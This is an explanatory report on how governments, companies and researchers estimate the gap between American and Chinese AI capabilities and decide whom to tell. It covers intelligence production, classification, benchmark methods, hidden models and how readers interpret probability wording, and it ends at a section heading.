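# Disclosing intelligence estimates of rivals' AI capabilities to governments and companies

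## What a capability estimate is and who receives it

Governments, AI companies and research groups all try to estimate how advanced their rivals' AI is, and they keep much of what they conclude private. Suppose an analyst at an American intelligence agency concludes that the best Chinese model is close behind the best American one. The agency must then decide whom to tell and in what form. It could give the president the full paper with its evidence, Congress a summary, the AI companies a single sentence, and everyone else nothing.

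In July 2025 the Trump administration committed in general terms to sharing such findings. Its AI Action Plan directs agencies to "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects", meaning the most advanced ones (reprinted in *Noteworthy*, 2025, from the Washington think tank CNAS, with comments from its researchers). The plan lists the bodies that should collaborate on this, including the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Security Council, but names no other recipients.

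Both withholding and disclosing an estimate can do harm. Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) observed that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch many policymakers completely off guard in early 2025, although some open sources had pointed to its importance months before. Guest argued that with more warning, leaders could plan a response. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that leaders who wrongly believe a rival is close may take risks with a dangerous technology that they would otherwise refuse.

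### Estimates and their neighbours

A capability estimate is a judgement, with its uncertainty stated, of what a rival's AI can do now or will do by a given date. Here is an invented one to keep in mind:

> The rival's best model trails ours by six months; 80% interval three to twelve months; moderate confidence.

A capability gap of six months means that the rival's best model today performs about as well as our best model did six months ago. The interval means that the analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that the true gap is between three and twelve months, which allows for an error of a factor of two in either direction.

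"Moderate confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment, whereas likelihood is how probable the judged statement is. Two analysts might give the same interval, one after weeks of testing the rival's released models and the other relying on two informants. One new report could overturn the second analyst's figure much more easily than the first's. Agencies have formal standards for this wording, but readers do not always interpret it as intended.

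People confuse estimates with several other kinds of information that circulate alongside them. One is the raw report, a single piece of information that nobody has yet properly evaluated, such as an informant's message that a laboratory has begun training a model on 50,000 smuggled chips. A raw report may contribute to an estimate, but it may also be mistaken or planted deliberately to mislead.

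A public benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test questions. In July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because newer American models had overtaken it. That drop could happen without any change in Kimi K3 itself. Such a ranking also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out any that American or Chinese laboratories are holding back.

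A forecast is a dated prediction that events will prove right or wrong, for example "a 30% chance that a Chinese company tops that ranking by next July". Estimates can also look ahead, but they rest on a judgment of the rival's present position and the evidence for it. *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 report by the Congressional Research Service, quotes a participant in the estimating process who denied that estimates are predictions and called them "considered judgments as to the likely course of events".

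Threat information concerns a rival's hostile acts. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An American company can act on that immediately by closing suspicious accounts. The sentence about six months doesn't identify anything the company could block. But the two kinds of information affect each other. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If so, better defences would widen the gap, and an analyst who ignored distillation would misjudge how fast the rival could advance on its own.

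### From collection to reader

*How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's guide to its eighteen organisations, divides intelligence work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The invented estimate might go through them as follows.

1. The president's advisers say that they want to know how far behind the rival's best laboratory is.
2. Agencies collect what they can. They intercept communications, talk to human sources, photograph data centres from satellites and read the rival's published papers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests some methods suited to AI, such as using electricity-grid data to track what data centres consume and keeping lists of the most important researchers.
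3. Specialists decode, translate and organise the material.
4. Analysts weigh the reports against each other, add context and write a judgement. Only now does the agency have what the guide calls finished intelligence.
5. The agency delivers the judgement to its readers, perhaps through the President's Daily Brief.
6. Readers respond, often with further questions, which start the cycle again. The agency also checks its own work for bias, accuracy and timeliness.

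Estimates on the largest questions go through a further layer of review before they reach the reader. The National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates, describes them as among the intelligence community's "most authoritative written judgments on national security issues". The first dates from autumn 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service, the council begins an estimate by circulating terms of reference, which define the main issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the agencies review it together. The heads of the relevant agencies and the director of national intelligence then formally consider it. Once they approve it, the estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

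An agency that disagrees can record its own view in the text or in a footnote. A dissent might say that one agency puts the gap nearer to twelve months because it doubts an informant the others rely on. The practice is old. CIA's *The National Intelligence Council's Intelligence Production* (1985), an internal memo, acknowledged that estimates "often reflect important differences of opinion".

John McLaughlin, who ran the estimating process as deputy director of central intelligence, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that estimates were slow to prepare and that negotiation watered down their judgements. For AI the delay could be a serious defect. Kimi K3 fell six places in about two months. If agencies took four months to agree on an estimate of a six-month gap, the estimate would describe an earlier stage of the race. The council can also produce a special estimate at short notice on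 a narrower question, but haste has its own risks. Agencies produced the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons in four weeks, under intense pressure, and parts of it were badly wrong.

Measuring the gap between American and foreign capabilities also requires information about both. National Intelligence Estimates cover foreign developments and, unlike net assessments, do not compare them with American capabilities. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS complains that the intelligence agencies look abroad while the Commerce Department looks at home, and that the government rarely combines their findings. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the risk with a case from late 1990, when intelligence assessments predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against authorising the war, largely because of this prediction, but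 the ground war ended within days. A former staff member said that the Senate Intelligence Committee had never received "blue team" information, meaning facts about America's own forces, and did not know that stealth aircraft would take part.

In AI, the blue team consists largely of unreleased models inside private companies. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. This access does little to reveal models that companies keep for their own use. An agency can therefore estimate a rival's capabilities correctly and still misjudge the gap between the two sides.

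### Classification and need to know

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules for classified information, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from the office that oversees classification, confirms that the order still applies. Officials choose among three levels according to the harm they could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

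A person needs more than a security clearance to read a classified estimate. The White House order *Access to Classified Information* (1995) also requires the person to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, in addition to being found eligible by an agency. The order defines need to know as a finding, by someone who already holds the information, that the recipient requires it for a government function. A senator on the intelligence committee easily meets that condition. The chief executive of an AI company may hold a clearance and still depend on an official's view of whether briefing the company serves a government purpose.

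Officials often most want to protect the sources and methods behind an estimate, meaning the people, devices and techniques that supplied the evidence. How much a disclosure reveals about these depends a good deal on its form. An estimate of six months may reveal little if anyone could reach it from public tests, but a narrow interval can reveal more. If public evidence supports only "three to twelve months" and an agency announces "five to seven", the rival has reason to suspect a leak in its own laboratory.

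An estimate built from public information can still be classified. Under the 2009 order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not and disclosing it would do damage. Under the same order, when secrets make up only a small part of a document, officials should put them in a classified addendum wherever practicable so that more people can read the rest. The House committee's November report is arranged this way, with public findings and a classified annex. Agencies can also use a tear line, a point in a classified report below which they write a less sensitive version for more readers.

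Most recent National Intelligence Estimates have remained classified, according to CFR's *National Intelligence Estimates*, and the public typically sees only declassified key judgements, if anything. US intelligence agencies do publish an annual threat assessment, and the 2026 edition calls China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported in March. That phrase includes no estimate of the gap in months, no range and no confidence level, so it could describe a gap of three months or twelve.

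### Estimates from outside government

Companies and research groups also make estimates, and some of theirs circulate more widely than the secret ones. In written testimony to a House committee, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that China lags by an average of seven months. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of roughly three to six months when it released its V4 model, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

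Outsiders can publish estimates based on open sources without anyone's permission, and critics can check their reasoning. But outsiders have no intercepted messages to draw on, and no statute provides for recording a colleague's dissent. Some also have a stake in the answer. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible government project to build very powerful AI, recommends keeping the people who track rivals strictly separate from the people who build the AI, since builders could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The same reasoning applies to a company that briefs officials on how close its competitors are.

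### The possible recipients

An estimate is useful to a decision-maker if it could change a decision. The main candidates face quite different ones:

- The head of government decides whether to press the country's developers to hurry or to give them room to slow down for safety work.
- Legislators decide what to fund and what to forbid. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Husted and Warner introduced in August, would require a report to Congress within 180 days and then yearly for three years, including a comparison of leading Chinese models with the best American ones.
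- Export officials decide whether to license a sale of advanced chips to a Chinese buyer.
- Allied governments decide whether to match American export controls at some cost to their own firms.
- Company executives decide how long to test a new model before releasing it. A four-month delay looks affordable if the rival is twelve months behind, and may cost the lead if the rival is three months behind.
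- Members of the public decide, as voters, whether to support candidates who promise to regulate AI or to win the race.
- The rival decides whether to speed up, hide its work or negotiate.

The list includes the rival because anything that reaches the public also reaches the rival. Rivals also make their own estimates. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article naming the American models Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats to cybersecurity. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) described it as the most detailed high-level account so far of how Beijing sees the security risks of AI.

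Sometimes the same person supplies an estimate and receives it. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. National Intelligence Estimates formally express the director's position, so Clayton now also helps to shape the policy that these estimates should inform. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2011 that agencies whose estimates become tied too closely to public debates may favour evidence for the policy that an administration already prefers.

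Before the agency decides who should get the six-month estimate, and how much of it, it needs to find out how a president, a licensing official and a chief executive would each read "moderate confidence". It also needs to know what would happen to policy if another agency estimated two months, or eighteen, and how people in earlier technology races misjudged their rivals, including whether they erred more often towards alarm or complacency.

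## How analysts measure the gap between rivals

An estimate such as "six months behind" usually starts from test scores, because outsiders can test a model once its developer releases it. Analysts then convert the scores into months and may adjust the result for what they know about the rival's chips, money and staff. Government analysts may also have secret reports on the rival's unreleased models. Any of these steps can move the figure by several months.

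### Testing released models

In the US government, this testing is the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish what it finds.

When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, it used nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To get a single number out of them it borrowed item response theory from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It then finds the capability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. On the scale that CAISI publishes, this amounts to:

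> odds of solving a task = 10^((model's capability − task's difficulty) / 400)

Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a 460-point difference that makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. V4 scored close to GPT-5, a model about eight months older, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

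The measured gap depends on how much weight each domain gets. CAISI weights its five domains equally. On its three mathematics benchmarks, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so an index of mathematics alone would show almost no gap, because both models are near the top of those tests. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

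Developers can also choose tests that suit them. On DeepSeek's published scores, V4 matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one of the science benchmarks, so the disagreement seems to come mainly from the choice of tests, not from false reporting. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and the questions in two of them are not public.

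Public test questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can also openly prepare for a test. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, reports that many companies buy training data for benchmarks where they trail. This raises scores on those benchmarks more than it raises general ability. The Beijing company Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between two of Anthropic's recent models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that Z.ai could not have prepared for. However, outsiders cannot check a private test, and CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race.

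Test conditions can also make the gap look larger or smaller without the tester noticing. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their main safeguards switched off, because a refusal to help with hacking would otherwise count as a failure. It also gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

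### Turning scores into months

Suppose the leader scores 159 on an index and the rival scores 150. If the best scores have been rising by 15 points a year, the 9-point gap equals 9/15 of a year, or 7.2 months. If they have been rising by 30 points a year, the same gap equals 3.6 months. An analyst who keeps using the old rate after the pace of progress has doubled will report a gap twice as long as the real one.

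Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the top score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also found that since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year.

Epoch AI measures how many months China trails the United States. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and finds how long ago the best American score was last at or below that level, counting scores within one point as equal. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months. That is the largest gap in the data, which run from 2023 to December 2025. The smallest is four months and the average is seven.

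Looking up when the leader had the follower's current score can give quite a different lag from dividing the score gap by the rate of progress. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of eight points and four months. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal almost seven months. The likely reason for the difference is that scores jump with each big release, so the top score can climb much faster than its long-run trend for a few months.

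The scores are also uncertain. In mid-December 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, about as high as any Chinese model in the data. OpenAI's o3 had become the first American model to pass that level in April, so the gap was eight months. But the uncertainty interval around Qwen3-Max's score ran from 139.8 to 153.2. At the bottom of that interval the gap would have been a year or more, and at the top there would have been no gap. Averaging over three years of models makes the estimate more stable, but an estimate based on one new model should have a wide interval.

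The gap as Epoch measures it grows by a day every day until the rival releases a better model, and it does not change when the leader releases a stronger one. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before, so China was six months behind on 16 June 2026. By 16 July it would have been seven months behind if Moonshot AI had not released Kimi K3 that day. This measure also cannot be used to predict how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present level, because the rival may progress faster or slower than the leader did.

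### Chips, money and people

Tests cover models that already exist. To judge what a rival could train next, analysts count its compute, and here the first difficulty is deciding which chips to count. Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser to President Biden, said in October 2026 that China makes only about 4% as many chips as the American company Nvidia. But according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he added that smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres raise its effective share to nearer 40%. An analyst who knew only the production figure would be wrong by a factor of ten. (Analysts also dispute the production figure.)

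Chips also differ in quality. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* compares Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Nvidia chip's peak speed when running models is 25 times as high. It also has twice as much memory and can move data to and from it about five times as fast. One Rubin chip might therefore count as two, five or 25 Ascends, depending on whether the task is limited by memory capacity, memory speed or processing speed.

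Even a correct total for a rival's compute wouldn't show how well the rival uses it. Epoch's data put the training compute of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 130 times that of DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, yet Grok 4 scored less than three points higher on the index. Epoch labels the Grok figure "speculative" and its estimates for DeepSeek are firmer. It has no figure for most of Anthropic's and Google's leading models. Anyone comparing American and Chinese training compute from public information therefore knows less about the American side.

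Chip counts can still give early warning. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips after the United States tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese firms. If that report is right, a chip count in the autumn would have pointed to weaker Chinese models months before any benchmark could.

Spending and staff are harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, and 50 notable American models to China's 30, according to Caixin Global (2026). *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by the GovAI researcher Zilan Qian, puts salaries at leading Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of American ones, so a comparison in dollars understates how much research time the Chinese laboratories can afford. Headcounts can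 also make Chinese laboratories look weaker than they are. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had one twentieth of Anthropic's staff, but four months later it released a model that CAISI placed only eight months behind the best American ones.

Qian makes a similar point about electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and spare power can't train a model without chips. An analyst can therefore learn little from the abundance of one input when another is scarce.

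### Correcting for unreleased models

The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) pointed out in July that the rankings in which Kimi K3 did well excluded Anthropic's Mythos, because the public could not use it. CAISI was able to test a preview of Mythos. On ExploitBench, where models try to build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the preview scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best released model in that comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Comparing only released models would have understated the American lead on this test by nearly half.

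If an analyst can estimate how far each side's internal models are ahead of its own releases, the correction is simple:

> full gap = public gap + leader's hidden lead − rival's hidden lead

Suppose the leader's public models are 7 months ahead of the rival's. The leader's best internal model is 4 months ahead of its releases, so the leader first reached the rival's current public level internally 11 months ago. The rival's best internal model is 1 month ahead of its own releases, so the full gap is 10 months. If the leader's internal models were instead 1 month ahead of its releases and the rival's were 4 months ahead, the full gap would be only 4 months.

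The hidden leads are usually guesses, and their errors add up. If the leader's hidden lead could be 2 to 6 months and the rival's 0 to 4, the full gap could be anywhere from 5 to 13 months. The hidden leads also change with policy. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. While a government holds back a release, the public gap can shrink even if the full gap stays the same.

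A government can ask its own country's companies about their hidden lead, but it needs secret collection to learn about a rival's, and little about that collection is public. Axios called China's progress towards the frontier one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. An agency would most like a copy of the unreleased model, which it could test as CAISI tests released ones. More often it might have to settle for an informant's account or an intercepted table of internal scores. Even an authentic table could mislead, because internal scores could be as flattering as published ones if the laboratory used similar tests in private. DeepSeek's published scores made V4 look six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's tests did. Satellite photographs of a data centre help analysts estimate how many chips it holds, but they can't show what is being trained on them.

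### The published US-China figures

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, gave one of the best-known early estimates in early 2025, when he put the American lead at three to six months. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* quotes his reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. This applies the look-back method to a single pair of models. He repeated the range later in 2025, as Alper reported for Reuters. By June 2026, he had left the post and was saying "six to nine months", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

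In October 2026, Sullivan put the gap at "somewhere in the order of six months or so". He and Sacks had both held posts with access to intelligence, so some audiences may give their estimates more weight. But Sullivan left office in 2025, before almost all the models that now matter came out. Sacks gave ranges and Sullivan a rounded figure, and neither gave a probability or a level of confidence.

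Other estimates compare open models, which people can download, with closed ones. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used data on the length of tasks models can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described its report as partly advocacy. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on hacking for the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

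Some analysts give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. Stanford's index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October 2026, based on scores on the LiveBench benchmark of 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model.

| Source | Date | Gap | Basis |
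|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, in Fox News | early 2025 | 3–6 months | R1 against o1 |
| Epoch AI | data to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4–14) | index of many benchmarks |
| Stanford, in Caixin Global | April 2026 | 2.7% | scores of the top models |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3–6 months | its own statement about V4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | about 8 months | tests of V4 in five domains |
| Sacks, in Fox Business | June 2026 | 6–9 months | spoken estimate |
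| CAISI | July 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 on hacking | tests of GLM-5.2 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | 4.4 months | task length, open against closed models |
| Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | October 2026 | about 6 months | spoken estimate |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | 3% | LiveBench scores |
| Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months | hacking, open against closed models |
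| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | up to 9 months | projection |

The November figure should be treated with caution. Tom's Hardware starts from an existing range of three to six months and argues that the gap could grow to nine as Chinese laboratories lose access to chips and American companies make distillation harder. It cites Barry's result as evidence of a gap in general intelligence, but Barry measured only hacking. It also cites stronger evidence, the current Artificial Analysis ranking, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, so that may explain part of the drop since the summer. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the public gap at the end of 2026, though the true gap is more likely to be above that range than below it.

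### Why the figures disagree

Some of the disagreement between estimates of the gap comes from their different units. Sullivan's estimate of six months and Bloomberg's of 3% date from the same day, and both could be right, because half a year of progress may add only two or three points on a test where the best models already answer most questions correctly.

The measured gap also depends on which rival model analysts choose. Epoch notes that the gap between China and the United States closely resembles the gap between open and closed models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Writers therefore often use one gap as a proxy for the other. The proxy works less well now that American companies such as Thinking Machines release competitive open models and Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 closed.

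Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how wide a range of skills each estimate covers. On its release in July 2026, Kimi K3 took first place in a public coding ranking, ahead of every released American model. The following week, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involved attacking a browser engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Chris McGuire took the assessment to mean that K3 was closer to six months behind on hacking, whereas Moonshot described K3 as comparable to the best American models. The testers called the results preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark.

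Distillation may produce this kind of unevenness. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for K3's weak results on hacking. One plausible mechanism is that the public versions of American models refuse many requests to build attacks, so anyone who trains on their answers gets few good examples. A model trained partly this way could look two months behind on everyday coding and much further behind on tasks the leader's products refuse. Its position would also depend on continued access to the leader's answers, and comparing scores cannot show that dependence.

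Finally, a model can score well and still be of little use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model behind Sacks's first estimate, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that companies pay for. By that standard, China was further behind in early 2025 than the scores implied, and has caught up more since. Hardware also limits how useful a model is. Mozilla's report lists 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3, and the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on the report's chart. Military usefulness is even harder to judge from a benchmark, because it also depends on whether armed forces have built the model into their systems and trained people to use it.

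### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Estimates of the gap can quickly go out of date, as the reaction to Kimi K3 shows. In the days after its release, Interconnects judged that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Sacks called K3's results "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and another Axios article was headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But by mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

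Kimi K3's fall looks larger in ranks than in months. By Epoch's method, the gap can't grow faster than time passes, so it could have grown by at most two months between mid-July and mid-September. Ranks depend on how many companies release something, and K3 dropped six places when four American developers overtook it within weeks of each other. A gap in months is therefore steadier than a rank, but it still needs a date because the strongest model can change quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and Kimi K3 replaced that model as the strongest Chinese one eight days later.

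### Absolute capability

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the government should focus less on the gap and more on what Chinese systems can do in absolute terms. A Chinese model that can run a cyberattack by itself endangers Americans whether or not an American model is better at it. CNAS adds that policy based on rankings leads to complacency when the American lead grows and to defeatism when it shrinks.

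British and American testers gave Kimi K3 and other models a simulated company network and an attack of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. A real attack would be harder, because the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise setting off alarms. Still, a company with such a network would learn more from that one success than from an estimate of the gap in months.

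Absolute assessments must come quickly to be useful, because anyone can use an open model from the day it is released. CNAS complained in June that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. CNAS wants them within 72 hours. The department has since become faster, taking 22 days for GLM-5.2 and seven for Kimi K3, though the Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking.

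The relative gap remains useful for predicting what a rival will be able to do next, which analysts can't tell from what it can do today. Suppose an American company finds that its newest internal model can break into well-defended networks. If the full gap is 10 months, as in the invented example above, and a Chinese laboratory keeps to the leader's pace, the laboratory will have a model with the same ability in about 10 months and release it about a month later, perhaps as a free download. Defenders have until then to repair their systems, or less time if the laboratory steals the American model.

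## How different readers interpret the same estimate

At a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, two former White House officials described the AI race with China in quite different terms, though they may well have had the same gap in mind. Jake Sullivan said that the United States held "a material lead" of about six months. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition, agreed that American models were ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck", as The Harvard Crimson reported.

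People can draw different conclusions from the same estimate because they understand its words differently, have different things at stake, or believe what suits them. An agency can fix misunderstandings by writing more clearly, but that does little about readers' stakes or motives.

### What the words mean to readers

In March 1951 American agencies published an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff later asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found that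 they had approved the wording with different odds in mind, ranging from 20% to 80%.

In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the officers privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". The writer expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

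Kent and a colleague tried to standardize the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. So they started again, this time choosing the odds first, and settled on five levels. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and they banned modifying it with adjectives such as "serious".

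Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought fixed definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss the intended odds however carefully the writer chooses the word. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed people who wrote and read intelligence estimates about the phrases used to express probability. Replies came from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a probability in steps of ten points, and the policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. There was a clear consensus that "likely" and "probably" meant a probability of 70 to 75%. There was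 none for "serious possibility", which drew answers mainly between 25% and 95%, or for "we believe", a stock phrase in estimates.

Where the two groups differed, the policy officers usually gave the lower figure. Their most common answer for "highly likely" was 80%, while the analysts' was 90%. Respondents also disagreed about vague dates. 19% took "the next few years" to mean two to three years, and 34% took it to mean two to five, so readers of a warning that China will catch up "in the next few years" could differ by at least two years about the latest date it allows.

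The survey was informal, and people who disliked putting numbers on words probably threw the questionnaire away. Still, only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, which suggests that people who objected to using numbers were a minority.

The current American standard is *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires analysts to express likelihood in one of seven terms, each with a percentage range, or in a matching set of synonyms. The table compares some of these ranges with Kent's and with how readers interpret the words. The last column comes from a review of earlier studies that *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used to score its own experiment.

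| Term | Kent's table | Wark's analysts (commonest answer) | Directive 203 | Average reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 90% | 95–99% | 86% |
| Very likely or highly probable | 87–99% | 90% | 80–95% | 85% |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 70–75% | 55–80% | 69% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | – | 45–55% | 50% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% | 20–45% | 16% |

Readers interpret "likely" as the directive defines it, but not "almost certain" or "unlikely". The average reader takes "unlikely" to mean 16%, which the directive defines as "very unlikely". An analyst who estimates a 40% chance that a rival will overtake the leader by next summer has to write "unlikely", and many readers will then assume the chance is 20% or less.

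An official scale could define probability terms such as "likely" the way people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood them better than the scales of the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

Under Directive 203, an analyst's confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because someone who reads "we have moderate confidence that the rival will probably overtake us" might discount the probability twice or take "moderate" to mean about 50%. The invented estimate of a six-month gap arguably breaks this rule, because it gives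 an 80% interval and "moderate confidence" in a single sentence.

The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have set different thresholds for them. To know what "moderate" means in an estimate, a reader has to look at the evidence behind it.

### Whether numbers work better

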